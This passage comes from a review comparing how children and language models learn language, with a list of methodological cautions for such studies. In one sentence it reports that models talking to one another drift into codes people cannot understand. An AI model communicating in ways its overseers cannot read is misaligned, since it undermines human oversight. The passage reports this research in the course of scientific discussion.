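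Interaction is harder to test because a researcher has to supply someone for the model to talk to. Frank cites as evidence that chatbots became good at conversation after developers trained them on people's feedback, but those models had already learned their grammar from text. In the BabyLM competition, student models that learned from a larger model did no better on language tasks than a plain GPT-2. Models can also talk to one another, but Warstadt and Bowman report that they drift into codes that people cannot understand. Speech addressed to children predicts their vocabulary, but Tsimane children, whom people rarely address, still learn their language. Conversation with adults may therefore speed up word learning without being necessary for grammar.

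The evidence that children have a better way of learning than language models is mostly indirect. Feng and colleagues infer it from how their models performed when trained on child-directed speech, but children's richer experience would explain those results equally well. Frank's 2026 comparison is more direct, since children's word learning sped up with age and the models' did not. But it cannot show whether children sped up because they learned how to learn or because they matured.

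Caroline Rowland and her colleagues combine perception, interaction and a changing learner in one account. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in *Brains over Bots* (2025), children stand out for how they learn rather than how much information they receive. Their senses give them coordinated cues, so they may see, touch and hear about a toy at the same moment. They also create their own chances to learn by crawling towards things and pointing at them, and they do this more as their social, mental and motor skills grow. The institute says that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to learn language. At the Denver average, that is about 430 billion words, close to the size of GPT-3's training set.

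This account would explain why adding still pictures to text does so little, since the pictures do not respond to anything the model does. It would also fit the acceleration that Frank found. But Dupoux's complaint about earlier verbal frameworks applies here too, because the same description could fit many mechanisms that make different predictions. Testing the account would require comparing a model that chooses what to attend to and influences which words it receives next with a copy that passively receives the same words.

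### Cautions

Several wrong or uncertain conclusions in this field came from leaving out a control or a number. The following practices would prevent them.

- State the budget in words and in presentations. Anyone who reads only "10 million words" will compare the model with a two-year-old, even if ten passes gave it 22 years' worth of listening.
- Match the vocabulary of the test to the training text. Otherwise a low score on verb agreement may only reflect unfamiliar nouns. Padovani and colleagues could not rule this out for their models trained on speech to children until they had built a test from words that occur in both corpora.
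- Run an n-gram model on the same test. Reali and Christiansen's simple models seemed to have learned the rule for yes/no questions until Kam and colleagues traced their success to common word pairs.
- Train the same model on an equal amount of other text. BabyBERTa's near tie with RoBERTa-base on Zorro made speech to children look like exceptionally good training data, but the same network did better on simplified news.
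- Use several random seeds and several samples of text. With a single run, McCoy and colleagues might have reported that their design followed the hierarchical rule 90 per cent of the time, or 17. Samples matter as well, since a difference between two children's recordings may be no larger than the difference between two samples from the same child.
- Do not fit any setting to the outcome being compared. Otherwise the match is partly built in, as it was between Raviv and colleagues' models and the children whose vocabulary scores helped to set them.
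- Test a finding at the new scale before carrying it from small models to large ones or back. The link between accurate prediction and human reading times reverses among the largest models. Grammar can change in either direction too, since GPT-2 handles yes/no questions that the child-scale transformers get wrong, and fails on the "wanna" questions that they mostly get right.
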